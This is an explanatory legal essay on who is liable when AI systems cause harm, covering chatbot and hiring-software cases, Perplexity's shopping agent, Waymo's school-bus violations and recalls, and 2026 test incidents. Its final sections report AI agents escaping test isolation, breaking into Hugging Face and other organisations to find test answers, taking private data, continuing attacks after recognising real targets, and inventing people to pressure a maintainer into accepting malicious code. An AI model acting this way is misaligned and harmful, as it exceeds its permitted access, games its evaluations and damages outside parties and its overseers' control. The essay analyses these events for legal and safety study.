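In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

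In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

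The tribunal found the airline itself negligent, so it did not need agency law. But the airline's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a legal agent, since companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers. The Hangzhou court reached a different result on a chatbot's promise of compensation, but the two cases are easy to reconcile because Air Canada had put its chatbot on its site to answer questions about its own services, and Moffatt had spent money because of the answer.

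### Workday and the employers

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants. He says every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, but did not sue any of the employers.

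The federal statutes Mobley relied on apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to proceed on that basis in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting applicants. Workday's use of software made no difference, because earlier courts had looked at what an employer delegated and not at how the legal agent carried it out. On this theory, Workday is the legal agent and the software is only its means of doing the work.

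Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical in which a supplier designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the supplier were not liable either, nobody would be.

Lin also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is the employer's legal agent. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claim that it discriminated on purpose. That left Mobley with a claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages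 a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The theory is weakest on control. Lin thought it useful to hold Workday liable partly because its customers did not seem to control it closely, but under the Restatement, agency requires the principal's control. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that a principal needs only the right to control, even if it rarely uses that right. Workday's customers can switch features off, audit the results, override a rejection or cancel the contract. This test seems too easy to meet, because customers of almost any online service can change its settings or cancel it.

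Chang's other test, how much the software's output counts in the decision, is more useful. The supplier is a legal agent if recruiters almost never override a recommendation, because it then works like a rejection, but not if they treat it as one opinion among several. By this test, a company that publishes a model's weights is not the legal agent of an employer who downloads and runs the model, since the employer never delegated anything to the company. Chang notes that lawyers suing Eightfold, whose software only recommends candidates, relied on credit reporting law instead.

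Chang argues that such liability would not cripple software companies, since recruiters and staffing agencies have operated under it for decades. Suppliers and employers can also agree by contract on who bears the cost. California adopted much of the theory in its October 2025 employment rules, which cover anyone who exercises an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated decision system.

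In June 2026 Judge Lin held that if Workday is a legal agent, it is liable under California law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs. This liability is direct rather than vicarious. She relied on a 2023 ruling by the state's Supreme Court (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

The case is now about how many people can sue together. Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025 to a nationwide group action over age discrimination, and in July 2026 she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring such claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse further class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor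 that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that a hearing on the class action is due in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

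Suing Workday is useful not only because it can pay, but also because it has records from thousands of employers. If its software does favour younger applicants, the pattern would appear in those records. Each employer sees only its own rejections, which may look unremarkable.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping assistant

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an AI agent called the Assistant. A user can ask it to find a product on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user's own computer exchanges all the messages with Amazon.

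Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity refused to make the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. JOLT Digest explains that the judge sharply distinguished the user's consent from Amazon's, which Amazon had refused to give.

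On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the anti-hacking statute, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The statute punishes "whoever", meaning any person or organisation, intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court concluded that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

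The court then had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's site. It defined access as entering a computer system. Since Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, it found that the user had accessed the site, with the Assistant's help. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how the judges distinguished an earlier case in which a company had itself caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes narrowly. They feared that Amazon's reading could make criminals of people who merely used an AI browser.

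The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says the answer might change if a developer controlled its AI agent more closely, or if its servers contacted the website directly. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that it did not decide whether the access was authorised.

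Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. A factual mistake could matter a great deal because the ruling depends on which computer contacted Amazon.

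The ruling may also expose users to more legal risk than the judges intended. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue users instead. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

Its reasoning is hard to apply to the bookkeeping agent. If the software runs on the shop's computer, the shop has accessed the supplier's system, but it did not intend to, and the statute requires intent. If the software runs on the developer's servers, the developer may have accessed the system, but nobody there intended to. The software initiated the login, but it is not a person. Possibly no one has broken the anti-hacking law, although the supplier could still sue for negligence.

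### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law faced the question of software agents decades ago, when companies began to let their computers place orders. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute adopted by every American state except New York, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without human review. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knows of it. A federal statute of 2000 adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

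An electronic agent is not a legal agent. The official comments to the model statute treat it as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They also anticipate programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and leave courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

If the law treats software as a tool, its user can be bound by contracts that agency law would let them escape. If a shop's bookkeeper ordered a yacht in its name, the shop could refuse to pay because no seller could reasonably think a bookkeeper had that authority. If the shop's software placed the order, the shop could not make that argument and would have to rely on the narrower rules about mistake in contract law.

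Those rules depend on somebody's state of mind. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two trading programs swapped cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to cancel them. To decide whether the side that profited had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority asked what its programmer was thinking when he wrote the software, because the software always did what its code prescribed. The same inquiry would reveal very little for a language model, because its programmers have no view on the particular transactions it makes.

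A model law that the United Nations adopted in 2024 suggests a better approach. Under an optional provision, a party cannot rely on an automated system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew or should have known that. This is close to apparent authority but does not require treating the software as a person. However, the provision protects users only from bad contracts, so it does not help a supplier who never agreed to anything but whose records have disappeared.

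### The autonomy defence in California

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. In a California lawsuit like Moffatt's, this would rule out the defence that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada.

Under AB 316, a claimant must still prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer of the bookkeeping agent therefore could not argue that the AI decided to delete the records, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen that it might. When an agent behaves unusually, these arguments are nearly the same, so a good lawyer will use the permitted one. The statute probably matters most in cases like Air Canada's, where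 a company has no other excuse.

### Proposals to treat AI as if it were a legal agent

Some scholars would hold companies liable for AI systems as employers are liable for staff. Anat Lior argued for this in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), treating the human or company behind the system as the principal. This approach would greatly help the supplier. For a design claim, the supplier would need figures it could hardly obtain, but in an employer-style claim the question could simply be whether a human bookkeeper who did the same thing would have committed a wrong, and he clearly would have.

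The first difficulty is that either the shop or the developer could be the employer. The shop gives the instructions and can switch the agent off, while the developer decides how it behaves. A court might hold both liable, but small shops would then pay for behaviour they cannot inspect. The second difficulty is the exception for independent courses of conduct. The deletion served the shop's purpose, however badly, because the agent was trying to make the accounts match. If a human employee had instead used the shop's account to mine cryptocurrency, this would fall outside the job, and the employer would usually escape liability. Applied to AI, the exception would remove liability for the most extreme autonomous misbehaviour, so reformers would have to drop it.

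Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI systems have no intentions in the relevant sense, so a company could reduce its legal duties by replacing staff with software. They propose closing that gap with objective standards. The law could presume that a system intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or require the people who design and use it to take reasonable care, and sometimes more than that. In defamation suits by public figures, this would conflict with the actual malice rule. In other areas, the proposal relies on negligence law, and courts would have to decide what reasonable care means for behaviour that nobody understands well.

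Daniel Gervais and John Nay prefer to keep intent and define it functionally, by how a system behaves rather than whether it has a mind. The bookkeeping agent searched old emails for a password, used it, and deleted only the records that blocked it. A court could call that intentional for legal purposes, much as it infers a person's intent from conduct. This could fill the gap in the anti-hacking statute if the law also attributed the intent to a company. The main objection is that it is easy to read too much into such evidence. The agent may have treated the password as one more document in its files, without representing another company's rights anywhere in its processing. Its written reasoning might help settle this, but models do not always reason the way their text suggests.

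*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that AI agents should have legal duties and that developers should design them to refuse illegal actions, even when a principal orders them. Its main concern is AI "henchmen" that would commit crimes for their users, particularly henchmen working for a government. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and replacing them with obedient AI would remove that check. The proposal stops short of legal personhood because the agents would have duties but no rights.

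A fine would not deter software that owns nothing, so enforcement would depend on people. A government could, for instance, require a developer to demonstrate before deployment that its agents obey the law. This requirement suits the bookkeeping example better than most liability rules do, because an agent can recognise in advance that breaking into a computer is unlawful. Many laws are much less clear. An agent that had to judge whether a price was unfair or a dismissal unlawful might refuse too often, or settle doubtful legal questions in a way that no court had approved. A government could also use law-following agents to enforce bad laws very thoroughly.

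Full legal personhood would let an AI system own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that such a status was unnecessary. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main objection in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). A company could put a risky activity in the hands of an artificial person with no money, and its victims would have nobody worth suing. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem, but legislators could require the company itself to carry it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, and the Future of Life Institute also opposes it in a leaflet.

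The strongest recent case for giving AI some kind of legal status rests on safety rather than compensation. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that capable AI systems with their own goals would have less reason to attack people if they could own property and rely on contracts. Whether this would work depends on the systems' goals, and a system able to evade the courts could also break its contracts.

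### Loyalty, authority and missing principals

Agency law describes some failures of AI agents unusually well. Its rules on authority fit an agent that was allowed to read invoices but deleted them. A shopping assistant that steers users towards retailers who pay its developer raises the duty of loyalty, a problem that a product claim would not cover if the goods arrived safely. Amazon made a similar argument when it said that Perplexity's Assistant might not choose the best product or price for the user. The Ninth Circuit found this weak evidence of harm to Amazon, as Cooley explains. A shopper might have more success with the argument against Perplexity if a court accepted that the company owed its users a duty of loyalty.

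Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency theory to identify problems of hidden information, discretion and divided loyalty, without claiming that software is a legal agent. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work for AI. Employers control staff with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, but none of these works in the same way on a system that needs no salary and takes thousands of actions an hour.

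Agency law is less suited to detecting flaws that many agents share. It examines one relationship at a time because one dishonest bookkeeper reveals little about others. But when 5,000 shops use the same bookkeeping software, they share its flaws. Each shop is a separate principal, and a legal agent's duty to report problems runs only to its own principal. If the software deletes one shop's invoices, the other 4,999 may never hear about it. In Mobley's case, agency law only brought Workday within the discrimination statute. His lawyers can look for a pattern across employers because that statute makes a group's treatment relevant.

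Treating AI as an agent also requires a principal who asked for something. When one AI agent delegates work to another, which then passes part of it to a third, the person who made the original request may not know the third exists, let alone what it is doing. In the break-ins disclosed in July 2026, nobody had told the AI systems to enter other companies' computers.

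## Driverless cars as vehicle and as driver

The passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination but does not control how the car drives. If the car breaks a traffic rule, two branches of law may apply. Vehicle law treats the car as a product, so a regulator checks whether it has a safety defect and can order a recall. Under traffic law, the police ticket a driver who breaks a rule. The two are easy to separate for an ordinary car, because a company builds the brakes and a person decides when to use them, but the company behind a driverless car is responsible for both.

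In the United States, a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regulates vehicles, while the states license drivers and write traffic rules.

### Who is the driver?

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how federal safety standards would apply to a planned car with no steering wheel or pedals. The regulations defined the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and this car would have no such occupant. Google suggested that the agency could disregard references to a driver, treat the software as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position whoever sat there. NHTSA (2016) accepted the software as the driver for several standards. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

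This gave Google only limited help. The brake standard required a foot control, and another standard required a manual control for cancelling the turn signal. NHTSA could not waive these requirements through interpretation, so Google would have to seek an exemption or wait for new rules. The agency did accept that warning lights need only be "visible" to the software, but it had no test for whether a computer can detect them. It needed one because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA relies on standard tests to check them. The letter also applied only to Google's design, and NHTSA could revoke it.

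The letter also didn't make anyone liable for a speeding ticket, since it was about equipment. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, requires each self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the car's driving while it drives itself. If no such person is on board, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. When a car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or suspend the authorisation. The Act holds self-driving cars to the safety standard of careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

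California has made a smaller change. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless taxi for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice carries no fine, but the manufacturer must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

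### The school buses in Austin

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, runs driverless taxis in Austin, Texas. Drivers there must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, and wait until it finishes loading. Cameras on the school district's buses record cars that don't. The district's police review the footage and mail a ticket to the car's registered owner, so they could ticket Waymo without deciding who had been driving.

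Cameras in Austin caught Waymo cars illegally passing school buses from the first week of school in August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The district mailed more than 6,700 tickets that autumn, and at first nobody noticed that some of them had gone to Waymo for the same violation. On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off, and a video of it spread online. Austin's school police reviewed their own footage only after that, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. They had found 12 violations by 29 October, when the district asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, equal to seven tickets.

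The federal agency, NHTSA, also learned of the problem from the Atlanta case. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation on 17 October, lists one incident, taken from a media report, and none reported by the manufacturer. The agency thought others had very likely occurred, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new version, installed on most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Engineers identified the problem in October, and Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5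 and 17 November.

This explanation does not account for every violation the cameras recorded. Waymo attributed 12 tickets to the defect, the earliest from 25 September, but the district had counted 19 violations since August. Phil Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, points out that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed (Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*). Because Waymo defined the defect as driving on after a stop, the recall did not cover violations in which the car never stopped, although both are the same offence under traffic law.

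On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Its letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists five violations since 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. In one, the car moved off while a student was still in the road. The last violation occurred on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the updates, so the five are weaker evidence against the fix than the district suggested.

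Waymo refused to stop, and the district could not force it to, because Texas bars local governments from regulating automated vehicles. NHTSA had more influence. On 24 November, the head of its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause, had a fix and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December, covering 3,067 driving systems. No car had to go to a garage, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated the software. The company still would not suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

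### After the recall

In early December the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses again on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). By March the district had issued 25 tickets, and Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo paid each one on time.

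The January incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

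NHTSA's investigators could find out whether a person made a mistake, which a ticket does not reveal and a software recall does not correct. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent in December, NHTSA defines the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to its operation. The agency asks for video of any remote assistance and the number of times each car has encountered a stopped school bus.

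That number would help settle how Waymo compares with human drivers. Koopman compares 24 tickets among about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12%, with roughly 1% for local human drivers. But NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 cars imply that each Waymo car drives around 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as far as a typical American car. Adjusted for distance, Waymo's rate would be about three times the human rate rather than twelve, which is still bad. Distance is only a rough substitute for the number of encounters with buses, which Waymo can count but the district can't.

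Koopman also cites the district's finding that about 98% of people ticketed in the first half of the school year did not get a second ticket. Whether Waymo is a repeat offender depends on who counts as the driver. If each car is a separate driver, most of the offending cars may have been caught only once, but if the software is the driver, it committed the same offence 25 times. Treating the software as the driver seems better, because the cars share it and a correction can reach all of them at once.

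On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix, although in Austin 19 of the 25 tickets came before then. NHTSA presumably knows about incidents in other cities, or about some that no bus camera recorded. It keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus tickets since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). That is encouraging, though a car that passes a bus without cameras will probably not get a ticket.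 NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, and could still ask for a wider recall.

### Counting, learning and ordering

| Authority | What it counted | When it learned of the problem | What it could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | Violations on camera: 19 by November 2025, 25 tickets by March 2026 | Cameras recorded it from August; police saw the pattern by October | A $300 fine each time |
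| NHTSA | One incident at first; later a large number, with the total confidential | From a media report, before 17 October | Documents and video; a recall if it finds a defect |
| NTSB | Individual incidents, in detail | Opened its investigation in January 2026 | Nothing; it issues recommendations |

The 25 fines total $7,500, a trivial sum for a company owned by Alphabet. A human with that record would probably have lost their licence, as Koopman says. Failing to answer NHTSA's questions could have cost Waymo up to about $139 million. But a recall requires a company to repair its product, and Waymo could keep driving past schools while it worked out whether the repair was good enough.

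Koopman thinks Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as a situation its cars could not yet handle, and kept the cars away from them. Waymo has since taken a similar step, restricting freeway driving when its cars had trouble with construction zones in 2026 until it had a fix, according to a later recall report (Waymo, 2026). Waymo chose that restriction itself, but British regulators will be able to impose one by suspending an authorisation. A 2025 Texas law also lets state officials suspend or restrict driverless services that endanger the public.

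The authorities also learned of incidents in different ways. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). A company does not have to file a crash report when its car drives past a bus without hitting anyone. Waymo received tickets for those near misses under traffic law, but nobody had to send copies to NHTSA.

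### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The traffic rule is useful mainly because it concerns outward conduct. The district did not have to prove an injury, a defect or anyone's intention before it sent a ticket. The federal anti-hacking statute, by contrast, requires intent. Legislators could write a conduct rule for software such as the bookkeeping agent, for example by fining a company whenever its agent uses a password without authorisation, even if the supplier loses nothing.

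Enforcement would be harder against a software agent than against a driverless car. A car has a number plate, and the bus had a camera. An agent that logs in with the supplier's password looks like one of the supplier's employees, and the evidence that it was an agent may be in logs that only its developer or the shop can read.

Many questions about general-purpose AI also lack a rule as clear as the one about school buses, which applies in all 50 states. No comparable rule specifies how often ChatGPT should have told Scott Winters to see a doctor. The British standard of a careful and competent driver works because millions of people drive and regulators know roughly how well they drive. The right comparison for a chatbot is less obvious, since it could be a doctor, a well-informed friend or a search engine.

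NHTSA also had staff who understood cars, and a statute let them demand Waymo's videos and internal analyses. The United States has no equivalent agency for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's AI Office comes closer, but it has much less experience than NHTSA.

Recalls would work only partly for other AI systems. OpenAI can update ChatGPT for everyone, much as Waymo updated its fleet in under two weeks. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot do this, because other people run their own copies and may have modified them. Even when a model stays on the developer's servers, somebody has to check that the update worked. NHTSA was still checking Waymo's update a year later, although it knew exactly which behaviour to look for.

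## The 2026 break-ins by AI systems under each classification

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had no equivalent of a Waymo car's number plate to identify its operator. The public learned whose it was only five days later, when OpenAI said that its own models had broken in during a test.

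### Three organisations' accounts

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet. Agents running on these models got online anyway and exchanged messages, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Most of them already had the answer they needed, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

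Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. The most serious case involved a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs against that company, the model concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real, then continued the attack. A newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion about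 a different target. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, then found a case in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

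All three are cases of autonomous misbehaviour. The testers had asked for hacking, but they wanted the models to attack only targets built for the test. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The distinction matters legally because a badly configured test suggests that the company was careless, while a model that continues after identifying a real victim suggests a defect.

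### Hugging Face under each category

| Category | Who owes the duty? | What triggers it? | Which harms count? | What must the claimant prove? | What reaches an authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, in injury claims | OpenAI, as manufacturer | Supply of a defective product, but OpenAI had supplied the main model to nobody | In the EU, none that a company suffers; in the US, financial loss only in some cases | A defect, and usually a safer design | Court documents, if Hugging Face sues |
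| Product, in EU safety rules | OpenAI, as developer of a model with systemic risk | Placing a model on the market, so lawyers dispute whether the main model counts | Those in the definition of a "serious incident" | Nothing, since the AI Office enforces the rules | An incident report, and answers to the AI Office's questions |
| Online platform | Hugging Face, as host | Notice of illegal content | Harm from content | That the host knew of the content | Nothing about the break-in |
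| Service judged by care | OpenAI | Careless testing that causes a loss | Damage to property; financial loss only in some cases | Carelessness, and a duty towards strangers | Court documents, if Hugging Face sues |
| Speech | Nobody | A statement to a listener, but the agents wrote to machines and to one another | Mainly harm to reputation | A false statement, and fault | Nothing |
| Legal agent | OpenAI, if the law treated software like staff | A wrong committed in the course of the work | Whatever the underlying wrong covers | That an employee who did the same would have committed a wrong | Court documents, if Hugging Face sues |

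The product liability claim would be fairly strong if OpenAI had sold the model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when their approved tools did not work, which a court could easily call a design defect.

Hugging Face was also not OpenAI's customer in the test. It had not accepted any terms of service or seen a warning, so OpenAI cannot use its usual defence that users know its models make mistakes. But Hugging Face also has no contract to rely on. Its losses were compromised systems, exposed data and the work of investigating and cleaning up. Many liability rules were not written for this kind of harm, because nobody was hurt and no equipment was physically damaged.

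The platform category produces an odd result because the only intermediary in the case, Hugging Face, is the victim. It hosts what its users upload, and one of OpenAI's models used it to publish a dataset. Under platform law, the question would be how quickly Hugging Face took that dataset down.

Proposals to treat AI systems like employees would suit this case better than they suit the bookkeeping agent, because OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents. The agents were still pursuing the task OpenAI had set them, though badly, so the exception for independent courses of conduct would probably not apply.

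### Why intent is a hurdle

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking statute that Amazon used against Perplexity, comes closer than any other law to banning the conduct itself. A victim can sue if investigating the intrusion and restoring its systems cost at least $5,000 within a year. But somebody must have accessed the computer intentionally, and no one at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

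The agents' written reasoning would be good evidence of intent against a human. One agent described its own attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued. But the Ninth Circuit treats an AI agent as a tool, so that remark cannot establish the company's intent unless a court attributes it to the company. Hugging Face also could not base its claim on careless engineering, because the statute expressly excludes civil claims for negligently designed software.

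Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September under California's version of the law (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). That version covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to do so. The provision on causing access helps LASST, because OpenAI did cause the access in the ordinary sense. LASST also cites the state's ban on arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, and argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

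The ban does not prove knowledge, so OpenAI can still argue that none of its staff knew about the break-in while it was happening. LASST's best reply is that in late May an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission, and that OpenAI restarted its tests in July after fixing only part of the problem. This shows that people at the company had reason to expect trouble, which courts usually call carelessness, or at worst recklessness, rather than knowledge. Public figures who sue over a chatbot's false statements face the same difficulty.

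LASST may also have to show that it is entitled to sue, because the computer-crime law gives the right to bring a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computers or data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group wants a court order to prevent further break-ins. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### Why negligence is the likelier claim

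Negligence requires no intent, and OpenAI has published much of the evidence that a claimant would need. The team that saw the warning signs in May did not convey their significance to the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software.

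The supplier in the bookkeeping example could not get these figures. They suggest that a precaution existed, that it worked, and that OpenAI was already using it elsewhere. The hundredfold figure is less useful than it looks, because the test was meant to show what the models could do without the usual restraints. The monitoring figure doesn't have that problem, because monitoring a model doesn't restrict what it can do.

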